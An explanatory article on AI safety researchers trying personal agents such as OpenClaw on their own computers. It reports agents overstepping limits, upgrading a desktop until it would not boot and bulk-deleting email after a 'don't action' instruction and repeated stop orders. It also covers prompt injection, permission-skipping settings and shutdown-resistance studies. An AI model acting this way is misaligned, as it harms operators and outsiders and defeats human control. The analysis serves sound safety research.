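# AI safety researchers trying out AI agents on their own computers: evidence, risks and norms

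## What the practice is and how a personal AI agent works

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act on a computer as well as write text. Some AI safety researchers run agents on their own laptops, home networks and email accounts, out of curiosity or to save work, and then publicly describe what happened. Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the research organisation Redwood Research, and Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, have both reported accidents from doing this. The term *informal self-experiment* refers to a researcher trying an agent on their own machine, accounts or data without a protocol or outside review.

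In a laboratory evaluation, testers run an agent many times on fixed tasks in an artificial environment and count the failures. A self-experiment is easier to distinguish from this than from ordinary use of a product. A researcher may install an agent to sort email, with no thought of research, and the episode becomes evidence only when they write about it afterwards. Planned studies fall between laboratory evaluations and use at home. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues recruited twenty researchers to probe six agents over two weeks and try to break them. The agents had live email and chat accounts, but each ran on an isolated machine in the cloud, away from anyone's personal files.

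It is unclear how many safety researchers experiment with agents on their own machines. A January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *--dangerously-skip-permissions*, says that some "AI-safety-focused people" use coding agents heavily and often let the agents run with no restrictions. The post criticizes this habit but gives no figure for how many people do it.

Reports of such trials raise questions about what one run on one machine can show about agents in general, whom the trial endangers besides the researcher who chose it, and what precautions and later disclosure the researcher owes other people. The answers depend a good deal on how agents work and what they can access.

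### One turn of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. The *harness*, the software around the model, does everything else. The *operator*, the person who sets up an agent and is responsible for what it does, might ask it to find a March invoice in their email and save it to a tax folder.

1. The harness assembles the model's input: standing instructions, a description of the available tools, the earlier conversation and the new request.
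2. The model produces output. This may be an ordinary reply, in which case the harness shows it to the operator and the loop ends. Or it may be a *tool call*, a structured request to do something, such as searching the mailbox for "invoice".
3. The harness checks the tool call against its rules, asks the operator for approval if the rules require it, and runs the command.
4. The harness adds the result, here a list of matching messages, to the input and sends everything back to the model. The next output may be a call to download an attachment, then one to move the file, until the model produces an ordinary reply.

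*Agent Loop*, the guide to the Strands Agents toolkit for building agents, and *Agent loop*, from the documentation of the popular personal agent OpenClaw, describe essentially the same cycle. After the first request, the cycle needs no further human input. One sentence from the operator can set off dozens of commands, and unless the harness pauses for approval, the operator learns of them only by watching or by reading the log.

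### What an agent can reach on a personal computer

A program that runs under someone's user account can do most of what that person can do. The software engineer Sophie Alpert pointed out in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop* (2025) that desktop operating systems do not put strong security boundaries between the programs running on a machine. These systems have some protections, but their designers did not plan for a program that follows instructions in whatever text it has just read.

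An agent with access to the shell, the interface for typed commands, can read, change or delete the operator's documents and code. It can also read passwords and API keys (secret strings that let a program use an online service) that other software has left in files. Keys for remote login may give it access to other computers on the home network. If the agent uses a browser profile in which the operator is already logged in to websites, it can act under the operator's name on those sites. OpenClaw's developers warn against using such a profile, and their software uses a separate one by default.

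An agent's *blast radius* is everything it could damage or disclose with the access it has. On a personal machine, the blast radius extends beyond the operator, because an inbox holds other people's messages and an agent that can send email can write to anyone. People who are affected by an agent but never agreed to take part are *outsiders*, and they usually have no way of knowing that the agent exists.

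### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is the main example of an agent that people install with this kind of access. It is free, open-source software that runs on the operator's own computer. It was released in November 2025 and was previously called ClawdBot and Moltbot, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026), which says it is most useful with complete access to a person's digital life. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 it had more than 330,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its developers call it "both a product and an experiment".

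The agent's central program, the gateway, runs continuously and connects a language model of the operator's choice to tools and to messaging channels such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. The operator can therefore send instructions from a phone while the agent works on a computer at home.

Plain text files govern the agent's behaviour. In the February 2026 version that Shapira and colleagues describe, AGENTS.md holds the operating rules, SOUL.md the persona and tone, and USER.md facts about the operator. The harness inserts these files into the model's input on every turn. MEMORY.md stores long-term facts and preferences, and daily logs hold running notes. The agent can edit all of them, including its own operating rules, so its instructions can change without the operator touching a file.

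OpenClaw also runs the agent when no one has sent it a message. In the February version, a "heartbeat" prompted the model every 30 minutes to go through a checklist and act on anything that needed attention. The developers have since replaced this with scheduled jobs, but a new installation still comes with a "Proactive check" that runs every half hour, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents rarely used such mechanisms to pursue goals unprompted and tended to ask for detailed instructions instead. This may be partly because scheduled tasks often failed to run. The models they used, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, are also now some way behind the best.

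OpenClaw's default settings tightly restrict who can contact the agent but place few limits on what it can then do. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, the gateway on an ordinary installation accepts connections only from the same machine, and on most channels an unknown sender receives a pairing code and their message is not processed. But once a trusted person has given an instruction, the agent runs commands on the computer without asking for approval. The contact restrictions therefore do little to protect a researcher whose own instruction goes wrong.

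### Context windows and compaction

A model's *context window* is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at one time, measured in tokens, or fragments of words. Long tasks fill it up, especially when tools return many pages of text. The harness then performs *compaction*, replacing older text with an automatic summary and keeping recent messages unchanged.

OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes how the current version compacts a session. With a window of a million tokens, compaction starts at about 750,000. The model that writes the summary receives at most about 40,000 tokens of conversation, roughly a twentieth of a session that size. Half of that allowance goes to the newest messages and a quarter to the operator's older ones, since those carry the requests and corrections. The harness limits each of the operator's older messages to 2,000 characters and drops some if they do not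 all fit. It also checks the summary for pending requests and exact identifiers. If repeated attempts fail, it keeps the best summary it has, and the developers acknowledge that older details and pending requests can then disappear from what the model receives. If the summary times out, the harness may discard older messages without a new summary.

The full conversation stays on disk, and before compaction the harness prompts the model to write important notes to its memory files. But the saved transcript affects the next tool call only if something brings the relevant passage back into the window. A rule typed into the chat, such as "Ask me before deleting anything", can therefore influence the model only while that message or an accurate summary of it remains in the window, whereas the same rule in AGENTS.md is loaded again on every turn. Both are text that the model usually follows, but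 neither physically prevents a deletion. OpenClaw's developers describe such instructions as "soft guidance only" and leave enforcement to tool restrictions, approvals and sandboxes.

### Permission prompts and the setting that removes them

A *permission prompt* is a request that the operator approve an action before the agent takes it. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, shows one by default before it runs a command or changes a file. John Hughes, in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action in the first place:

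- It goes further than the operator would approve in pursuit of the task, for instance by using a password it came across.
- It misjudges what an action will affect, such as treating a shared resource as its own.
- An attacker's text redirects it.
- The model pursues a goal of its own, which Anthropic had not seen in practice at the time.

A prompt lets the user catch any of these if they read it. Many people stop reading, a pattern Hughes calls approval fatigue. Alpert admits to approving most requests, and a commenter on the LessWrong post complained that a hundred requests an hour were too many to check for danger without spending time on the details.

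Claude Code has a setting, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, that turns off permission prompts. Docker's *YOLO Mode* lists equivalents in OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. YOLO stands for "you only live once". OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes YOLO as the default for commands on the host computer, so operators have to turn prompts on themselves, whereas Claude Code has them on by default. In an accident report, "the agent never asked" may therefore describe a default that the researcher did not change.

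Some agents also offer intermediate settings. Anthropic's auto mode sends riskier actions to a second model, which blocks those that appear to exceed what the user authorised. OpenClaw offers an automatic reviewer that can refer a command to a person.

### Sandboxes

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. It may be a container, which isolates a group of programs on one computer, or a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer. In documentation quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic advises people who skip permissions to do so in a container without internet access. It lists data loss, system corruption and data theft among the dangers.

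OpenClaw supports sandboxes, and its standard container has no network connection and a read-only system. But according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, sandboxing is off unless the operator configures it. One reason people leave it off is that isolation makes a personal agent much less useful. For example, an agent can't answer email without a network connection. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because each new capability has to be configured separately and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

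### Prompt injection

The model receives the operator's request, the contents of a file and the body of a stranger's email as text in the same context window. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone exploits this by planting instructions in a web page, file or message. If the attack works, the agent obeys them as if its operator had written them. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to disclose the rest of the agent's context.

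OpenClaw's developers state that prompt injection is "not solved" and that it can happen even when only the operator can message the agent, because malicious instructions can arrive in search results, attachments or pasted text. They recommend tightly limiting the agent's tools and using the strongest current models, since weaker ones are easier to hijack.

Data theft becomes possible when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", a term cited by Krebs on Security. An email assistant with permission to send meets all three conditions in its normal work.

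### Why researchers do it

The most common reason for using agents is probably that they are useful. The LessWrong post acknowledges that they are very useful and treats the argument that people doing important work should have them as a serious one. People are willing to turn off the permission prompts largely because agents work faster without them. Willison, who is not a safety researcher, writes that Claude Code without the prompts feels like "a completely different product", because the user can leave it working and do something else.

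Curiosity also leads people inside and outside the field to try agents. Willison (2025) quoted a developer who liked to give coding agents more and more freedom to see how far they could go, until one wiped a production database password.

Safety researchers also have professional reasons to try agents themselves, because using a system teaches things that are hard to learn from published scores. Shapira and colleagues expected email to be simple to set up, but their agent could not register an account by itself, and they needed a second AI tool to get the agent working. They also argue that existing safety tests are often too constrained and hard to relate to real deployments.

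A trial can be realistic without running on a researcher's own laptop. Researchers have tested agents that had unrestricted shell access and dealt with real people, using rented machines and newly created email accounts. A personal computer adds years of correspondence and working credentials, which makes the trial closer to how people would use a personal assistant but also gives the agent access to other people's messages.

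## Two accidents reported by safety researchers

Buck Shlegeris and Summer Yue each had an accident after giving an agent access to something they used every day. Shlegeris's agent ran in a home-made harness and had access to a home network with a desktop computer on it. The accident happened in September 2024, before Claude Code or OpenClaw came out. Yue's accident happened in February 2026, when OpenClaw had access to a personal email account. Neither researcher reported an attacker, and both agents did the damage with ordinary commands.

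### A desktop computer that stopped booting

Shlegeris's agent consisted of Anthropic's model Claude and a Python script on his MacBook that served as the harness. He described the accident in a post on X, which Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates* quotes. He also published a transcript of the session, *agent_log.txt* (2024), under the username bshlgrs, after blacking out a few names and addresses.

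The script ran commands without asking for approval and stopped any that ran longer than 15 seconds. In his standing instructions, Shlegeris told the model to put a shell command in almost every message and, if it could continue without his help, to "just continue rather than asking the user something". The model had to ask before emailing people unless he had directly requested the email, but he told it "you don't need to ask before installing software".

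The agent could control the desktop because of two arrangements that programmers often make for convenience. The laptop held a cryptographic key that the desktop accepted in place of a password, so the agent could log in as Shlegeris. The desktop also let his account run administrator commands without a password. The agent could probably have damaged other machines too, since the laptop had three login keys loaded and the standing instructions named two other computers that the agent could use.

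On the evening of 29 September, Shlegeris asked the agent to connect to the computer on his network that was open to SSH, the standard program for remote login. He didn't know the desktop's local address. The agent first logged in to one of the computers named in its instructions, and Shlegeris told it that he meant a machine on his local network. He then walked away and forgot about the agent. The log gives times for most of what followed:

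- At 18:50 the agent was scanning the home network. Several scans failed before one found the desktop.
- At 18:52 it logged in, which completed the request.
- Over the next minute it checked the desktop's disk space, memory, running programs and system log, and ran a test container. It then looked for software updates and started to upgrade 268 packages and install a new kernel, the core of the operating system.
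- The upgrade took far longer than the 15-second limit. By 18:55 the agent had started a second upgrade alongside the first and written a script to record progress.
- At about 18:59, while the installer was still setting up the new kernel, the desktop restarted.
- At 19:01 the desktop was running again, but on its old kernel. The agent regenerated the boot menu to include the new one and restarted the machine, which did not come back.

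The agent decided to upgrade less than a minute after logging in. It noted that a full upgrade might require a restart, checked that nobody else was logged in, and judged it safe to proceed. It did not consult Shlegeris, and his instructions did not require it to. They told it to include a command in almost every message. Because the script appears to have returned control to him only when a message contained no command, this amounted to telling the agent to keep going.

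The first restart seems to have been an accident caused by the script that ran the agent's commands. The agent had written a message of advice that included the restart command and a warning to run it only "after you're certain the upgrade has completed". The next attempt to connect failed, apparently because the script had run the command anyway, as it did with anything marked as a command. A reader who commented under the log drew the same conclusion.

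This restart probably also explains why the computer later failed to boot. Linux normally needs a file called an initrd to reach its main disk at startup. When the agent regenerated the boot menu, the output listed an initrd for each of the two older kernels but none for the new one, which suggests that the restart had interrupted the installer before it created the file. The agent had also just noticed that the new kernel was missing from the list of fully installed packages, which it called "unexpected". It still announced that the menu update had succeeded and restarted the machine. Shlegeris wrote in his post that the update had succeeded, and he did not give a cause for the failure. Confirming this explanation would require the error messages on the desktop's own screen.

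Shlegeris could have prevented all of this by stopping the agent just after the login. Stopping it later would have been risky too, because an interrupted upgrade can also break a system. He wrote that he came back after ten minutes, saw that the agent had edited the boot configuration, and "was amused enough to just let it continue". It is unclear how much this choice mattered. The log does not record when he returned, and the agent ordered the final restart in the message right after it updated the boot menu. He may have had only seconds to prevent the restart, or the machine may already have been down. His next message, asking the agent to try connecting again, came after it had given up on reaching the desktop.

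The accident left Shlegeris's own computer unable to start. A failed boot does not in itself erase files, and he did not report losing any. Nobody else appears to have been harmed.

He mostly explains the agent's behaviour in human terms, writing that it "decided to continue" after logging in and "got impatient" with apt, the program that installs software on Ubuntu. A simpler explanation for the apparent impatience is the 15-second limit, which kept returning control to the model while the upgrade was still running. His post does not discuss the standing instructions, although they probably contributed a good deal to the accident.

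A reader asked to see the script's code, which would show exactly how it handled the restart command. It is also unclear from a single session whether the same request would usually lead to an upgrade.

### Bulk deletion in a personal inbox

Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and messaged it from her phone. It had worked well for weeks on a small trial account she called her "toy inbox". According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was archiving old email from other accounts when she added her personal one.

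She asked it to check this inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". She gave this instruction in the chat rather than in one of the files that OpenClaw loads on every turn.

On 23 February 2026 she posted about the accident on X, with screenshots of the conversation. Willison reproduced her posts and described a screenshot in which the agent runs one command after another on her Gmail account. The model's comments on the commands include "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a list to keep, and "Keep looping until we clear everything old". By this point the agent was clearing out the inbox, although she had asked only for suggestions.

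At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. She then ran to the Mac mini and killed all the agent's processes. Stopping it took at least three minutes from her first message, and she managed it only because she was near the machine. The screenshot does not show how long the deletions had been going on before she noticed.

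Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue afterwards that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". All of her messages contained other words. It is unclear whether they reached the model. A harness can hold a new message until the current run finishes, in which case the model would not have received her objections during that run. If the model did receive them and carried on, it disobeyed a direct and recent order. That would be a more worrying failure, and losing an older instruction would not fully explain it.

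#### How much the agent deleted

Published accounts of the damage vary widely. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a conference that OpenClaw "deleted her entire inbox". TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that it deleted more than 200 emails. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), gives the number as "hundreds". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which is based on a single press report, describes only an attempt to delete emails.

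Yue's own material rules out some of these versions. Her joke about watching the agent "speedrun deleting your inbox" contains no number. In a later exchange, quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, she told the agent that it seemed to have been deleting her emails without approval. It replied, "I bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails from your inbox". If the reply is accurate, the agent did more than attempt a deletion. The claim that it deleted her "entire inbox" looks like an exaggeration, since the command in the screenshot spared recent messages and those on the list to keep.

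The agent probably removed hundreds of messages from the inbox, moving some to the trash and archiving others. Yue's posts don't show the exact number or how many went to each place. The figure of "hundreds" comes from the model's own description after the event, which could be wrong.

Whether the messages were trashed or archived affects how serious the loss was. Archiving a Gmail message removes it from the inbox but keeps it in the account, and trashed messages normally stay in the trash for 30 days. So Yue could probably have recovered most or all of them, though the published accounts do not establish whether she did.

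#### Yue's explanation

Yue wrote that her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. This is plausible, since a large inbox fills the context window faster than a small one. The Daily Star also reports that other users complained on GitHub of losing days of context to compaction.

Some press accounts state this diagnosis as fact, but some evidence doesn't quite fit it. When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait for approval, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." A model that had lost the instruction should not have remembered it. However, her question repeated the rule, and language models often go along with what a question assumes. The agent may also have found the original message in its saved history. Or the rule may have been in the context window throughout, and the model failed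 to follow it. The apology doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

It is also unclear why losing the rule would lead to a mass deletion. If her whole request had disappeared, the agent would have had no reason to touch the inbox. The summary may have kept the general job of clearing old email, which the agent was already doing in other accounts, but dropped the condition attached to her inbox. The comment about clearing "everything old" fits this explanation but does not prove it.

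Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports a second possible cause. An X user suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all the "be proactive" passages she could find in its instruction files beforehand, but added, "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet."

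The transcript that OpenClaw keeps on disk could settle much of the question. To confirm Yue's diagnosis, it would have to show a compaction between her instruction and the first unauthorised deletion, with the rule missing from both the summary and the recent messages kept alongside it. If either still contained the rule, the diagnosis is wrong. The exact input to the model at the first deletion would be better evidence, because it would include the instruction files and so show whether any "be proactive" text remained. It could also help rule out prompt injection by a message in the inbox, although nothing in the screenshots points to that.

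Yue took responsibility for the accident, calling it a "rookie mistake" and saying that weeks of success on the toy inbox had made her overconfident. If compaction was the cause, even months of testing on that inbox might not have revealed the danger, because a small inbox might never have filled the context window.

The agent wrote that it would not happen again and that it had saved to its memory the rule that it must show the plan and get explicit approval before executing it. Saving the rule there makes it more likely to survive compaction but does not prevent the agent from breaking it.

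### Exceeding a task and losing an instruction

Shlegeris's agent went beyond what he had asked for without breaking any rule he had given it. It treated an unfamiliar computer as something to inspect and improve, and his instructions gave it wide permission to do so. Better wording, such as telling the agent to stop once it had logged in, might well have prevented this accident. Yue had given her agent a clear limit of that kind and the agent crossed it, so her case is evidence that wording alone is not enough.

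If Yue is right about compaction, the harness appears to have contributed to both accidents. In her case, the model would have exceeded its task while working from a summary that no longer contained the limit, so the main fault would lie in the harness. If the limit was still in the context window, the fault lies mainly with the model, and a safer method of compaction would not fix it. In Shlegeris's case, the harness was his script, which apparently ran a command that the model had output with a note to the reader not to run it yet. Headlines about a "rogue" AI obscure the harness's role because they attribute everything to the model.

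The cases also differ in how much human supervision could have achieved. Shlegeris was away for most of the session and did not try to stop the agent when he returned. Yue was watching and told the agent to stop three times, but she had no way to force it to stop from her phone. Being present helps only if the operator can stop the agent without the model's cooperation, for example by killing the processes on the Mac mini in Yue's case.

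Both accidents harmed only the researchers themselves, but Yue's could have harmed others, because the agent had access to an account full of other people's messages. The Daily Star cites a Bloomberg report about Chris Boyd, a software engineer outside AI safety who gave the same software access to his iMessage account. OpenClaw sent more than 500 unsolicited messages to his contacts.

Shlegeris's report is much better evidence of what went wrong than Yue's. His transcript contains the instructions, the commands and their output, so readers can check his account and find a likely cause that he did not mention. Yue's screenshots show that the agent acted without approval and continued after she objected, but they do not contain enough information to test her explanation.

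## What a single report can and cannot show

A single genuine failure shows that failures of that kind can happen, but not how often. Researchers call such evidence an *existence proof*. Shlegeris's log shows that an agent asked only to connect to a computer may go on to upgrade the operating system and leave the machine unable to start. It does not show what share of such requests end this way, or whether another company's model would have stopped after logging in. The log suggests a likely cause, but confirming it would take further runs.

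Yue's screenshots prove that an OpenClaw installation can go on deleting email after its operator has objected three times. They don't prove that a model can disregard an order it has received, because the harness may have kept her messages from reaching the model. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected 698 incidents from posts on X and treated the clearest as "real-world proofs of existence", meaning that at least some models behave this way in some circumstances. One entry closely matches Yue's accident and describes the agent as "explicitly ignoring multiple 'STOP' commands", but her screenshots don't show whether the model received them.

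A report that refutes a claim matters more if many people believed the claim. Hardly anyone thinks that language models never make mistakes, so a report of one more mistake changes little. But many operators seem to rely on telling an agent to wait for approval, so a single well-documented case of an agent acting without it is a good reason to add a second safeguard.

### Thirty days without a failure

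A report of success may not show that serious failures are rare. Suppose a researcher runs an email agent for 30 days and nothing goes wrong. If the agent has the same chance *p* of a serious failure each day, independently of the other days, the chance of 30 clean days is (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 9.5%, so at 95% confidence the trial does not rule out an average of one serious failure every ten or eleven days.

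The *rule of three* is a shortcut for this calculation. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/*n*. For 30 days, that is 3/30, or 10%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 days without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes more than eight years. Counting tasks instead of days gives a smaller percentage for the same risk. If the agent did 50 tasks a day, the limit is 0.2% per task, or nearly 10% per day.

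A single failure in the same 30 days would also leave the rate uncertain. The 95% interval would run from about 0.08% to 17% per day, or from less than one failure every three years to about one every six days.

Medical researchers use the rule when a drug trial records no cases of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining the results of such trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. People who run agents at home may not look thoroughly. An operator who never reads the log may count a day as clean even though the agent copied a password into a shared document.

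The calculation also applies only to the conditions of the trial, so Yue's weeks with her toy inbox may have set no upper bound on the risk from compaction. Software updates cause a similar problem, since 30 days may span several versions of the harness.

### Ten posts about the same failure

Readers of social media see failures that somebody chose to post. They rarely know the *denominator*, the total number of runs or users those failures came from. In the invented figures below, very different situations each produce ten posts.

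| Users | Chance of failure per user | Failures | Share of affected users who post | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | all | 10 |

The agent in the first row is ten times as dangerous to its user as the other two, but a reader couldn't tell this from the posts alone. Trends are just as ambiguous. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026, a period that includes the release of OpenClaw. They acknowledge that the rise could come from a change in how models behave, more people using agents, or more attention to such incidents.

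The absence of reports is also weak evidence. If only one in ten affected users posts about a failure, there is still about a 12% chance that 20 separate failures would produce no posts. *Missing data as data* makes the same point about burglary: hearing of no burglaries from 99% of a city's residents would suggest that burglary is at least rare there, while hearing of none from 10% would be much weaker evidence of that.

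Drug regulators have long dealt with voluntary reports of this kind. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance explicitly advises against using such reports to estimate how common a side effect is. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* explains that investigators can instead check whether there are more reported cases than chance would produce among the people who took the drug. They may repeat the calculation with up to ten times as many cases to allow for under-reporting.

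Doing this for agents would require knowing how many people gave an agent a particular kind of access and how often similar accidents happen without agents, since people also delete the wrong emails and break their own computers with upgrades. Outsiders usually lack both figures.

### Getting more out of one case

Doctors have found ways to make published accounts of single patients more informative, and the simplest is a reporting standard. *Tracing Data Journeys Through Medical Case Reports*, which defends such reports as more than anecdotes, describes the CARE guidelines as a 13-item checklist intended to make case reports more complete and easier to compare. In *The CARE (CAse REport) guidelines and the standardization of case reports*, the designers say they wanted to balance adequate detail with concise writing. *Writing a Case Report or Case Series* advises authors to imagine a reader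 who has never met the patient and needs to understand why the doctors made their decisions.

A saved log of an agent's session can record every instruction, command and result, which is more detail than any doctor has about a patient. The log is most useful together with the names and versions of the model and harness, the instruction files and the permission settings. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the agent's behavior came from the defaults or from how the user set it up.

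#### Stopping and restarting

A doctor who suspects a drug can stop it and see whether the patient improves. If the symptoms return when the patient takes the drug again, the evidence that the drug caused them becomes much stronger. *Correlation versus Causation?* examined 226 reports of liver and bile-duct reactions to the painkiller flupirtine. In 14 of them, the patient had restarted the drug and the outcome was known, and in 13 of those the problem returned or got worse. Most of these patients had restarted the drug themselves without medical supervision. Doctors would rarely recommend restarting it because of the danger.

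Improvement after stopping a drug was weaker evidence. In 32 of the reports, the patient improved but the report gave no information about other medicines, and some of these patients had probably stopped several painkillers at once. Restarting a drug can also rule it out as the cause. *Drug induced pancreatitis*, a review of case reports, found eight cases in which the inflammation did not return when the patient took the drug again. In two of them, the drug had met standard criteria for a "probable" cause.

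Killing an agent's processes ends the deletions but doesn't show what caused them, because the model, the harness and any scheduled jobs all stop together. Stopping all of a patient's medicines at once leaves the same uncertainty about which one caused a reaction. The equivalent of restarting a drug is to run the agent again from the same state, with its memory files restored, preferably on a separate machine with an invented mailbox. Yue's agent wrote a new rule into its memory after the accident, so a second run on the same installation would have tested different instructions.

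A researcher who has the exact input the model received when it chose the harmful step can send that input to the model a hundred times, run none of the resulting commands, and count how often it proposes that step. This is cheaper and safer than rerunning the agent. In Shlegeris's case, the moment to test would be just after the agent logged in to the desktop.

#### Changing one setting at a time

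An *N-of-1 trial* is a controlled experiment on one patient, who switches between a treatment and a comparison several times, often in random order. Pauses between treatments let the effects of the previous one wear off. Where possible, neither the patient nor the person judging the result knows which treatment is in use.

The same design suits agents well. In Yue's case, a researcher could vary whether compaction occurs, whether the rule is in the chat or in AGENTS.md, and whether the files tell the agent to be proactive. Restoring a snapshot before each run replaces the pause. A colleague who doesn't know which settings were used could judge from the log whether the agent broke the rule.

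Safety researchers have used this approach in the laboratory. The research organisation Palisade Research had reported that some models, partway through a set of maths problems, would sabotage a script that was about to shut them down. For Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a team built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 episodes under each set of conditions:

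- When the shutdown notice came as a surprise, the model complied at once in 7% of episodes. The team counted anything else as non-compliance, even an attempt to save its work first.
- When the instructions warned of a possible shutdown and told the model to allow it, compliance rose to 84%.
- When they added that allowing the shutdown took precedence over every other instruction, it rose to 100%. It stayed there when the team also told the model that a newer one would replace it.
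- When the shutdown came after the maths was finished, the model complied every time, even with the original instructions.

The comparison suggests that the behaviour came from unclear instructions about which task mattered more, though a reader who saw only one transcript from the first condition might have concluded that the model wanted to survive. One commenter replied that a model may still reason that staying on helps it finish its work, but give a clear order more weight. A Palisade researcher agreed that the behaviour came largely from a drive to complete the task, but said that the same instruction had not eliminated it in every model they tested. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, which differed substantially and were sensitive to the wording and position of the instruction. Changing a setting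 can show what alters the behaviour in one set-up, but people may still disagree about why.

### When a rerun gives a different answer

A drug reaction that returns in 13 of 14 patients is easy to test. Agents are often less consistent, because the model's output is partly random and a small early difference can change the rest of the run. If a failure occurs in 5% of runs, a researcher needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A single rerun without the failure is therefore only weak evidence against the original report.

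In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured how large this variation can be. They asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times under fixed settings. Runs of the same combination typically differed more than the averages of the six combinations did. When they compared two combinations on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Reliably detecting the differences between agents would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

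Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data. At that rate, someone who made three runs would have about a 90% chance of seeing no violation. The seven highest scores all came from runs that broke the rules, so a user who looked only at the results might have mistaken a violation for an unusually good run.

Scores on standard tests of coding agents also vary between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason et al., 2026) ran six set-ups ten times each on 500 programming problems and found that the score from a single run could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of agents that build web applications, the average scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 differed by 0.001, while each model's score varied by about 0.025 between runs. If averages over many tasks vary this much, two anecdotes cannot show which of two agents is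 better.

Repeating a run many times is sometimes affordable. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that the same job cost $0.08 a run with one agent and $1.86 with Claude Code on the same model, so a hundred repetitions would have cost between $8 and $186. Keeping the model constant is harder. Most people use models that run on a company's servers, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that the software behind a model's name can change at any time. Companies also withdraw old models, and outsiders then can't repeat the original run. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, avoids this problem, but only if the researcher was already using one when the accident happened.

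### The comparison with ape-language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known criticism of anecdotes in AI safety. Its authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The paper compares attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes with research on *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people did not intend.

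Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Stories like this persuaded many people that apes could combine words to make new meanings, though nobody had worked out how often an impressive combination would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show the same ability in his own chimpanzee, Nim, but when he documented every session and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", 16 signs long, was a repetitive demand for an orange.

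Summerfield and colleagues see the same weakness in a well-known story about GPT-4, which told a TaskRabbit worker that it was blind to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA. People who retell it often omit that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the browser. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can illustrate a risk, but want them accompanied by counts and a clear description of the circumstances. They compare a single incident to a tennis player wrongly calling a serve out, since only a pattern of such calls could distinguish cheating from a mistake.

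Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment and who worked on several of the criticised studies, largely agreed with the critics about anecdotes in a personal reply. He thought anecdotes were acceptable as existence proofs if nobody read more into them. He considered controls essential for measuring how likely a model is to misbehave, but less important when a tester is looking for any exception to a claim that the model always follows its rules. He also doubted that researchers should take the blame whenever journalists exaggerate, and he defended describing models in terms of beliefs and desires.

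The history of animal research can also support the opposite lesson. Asterisk's essay *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are*, which is not a reply to the paper, describes how scientists' fear of treating animals as human led them to overlook complex thinking in crows, octopuses and bees.

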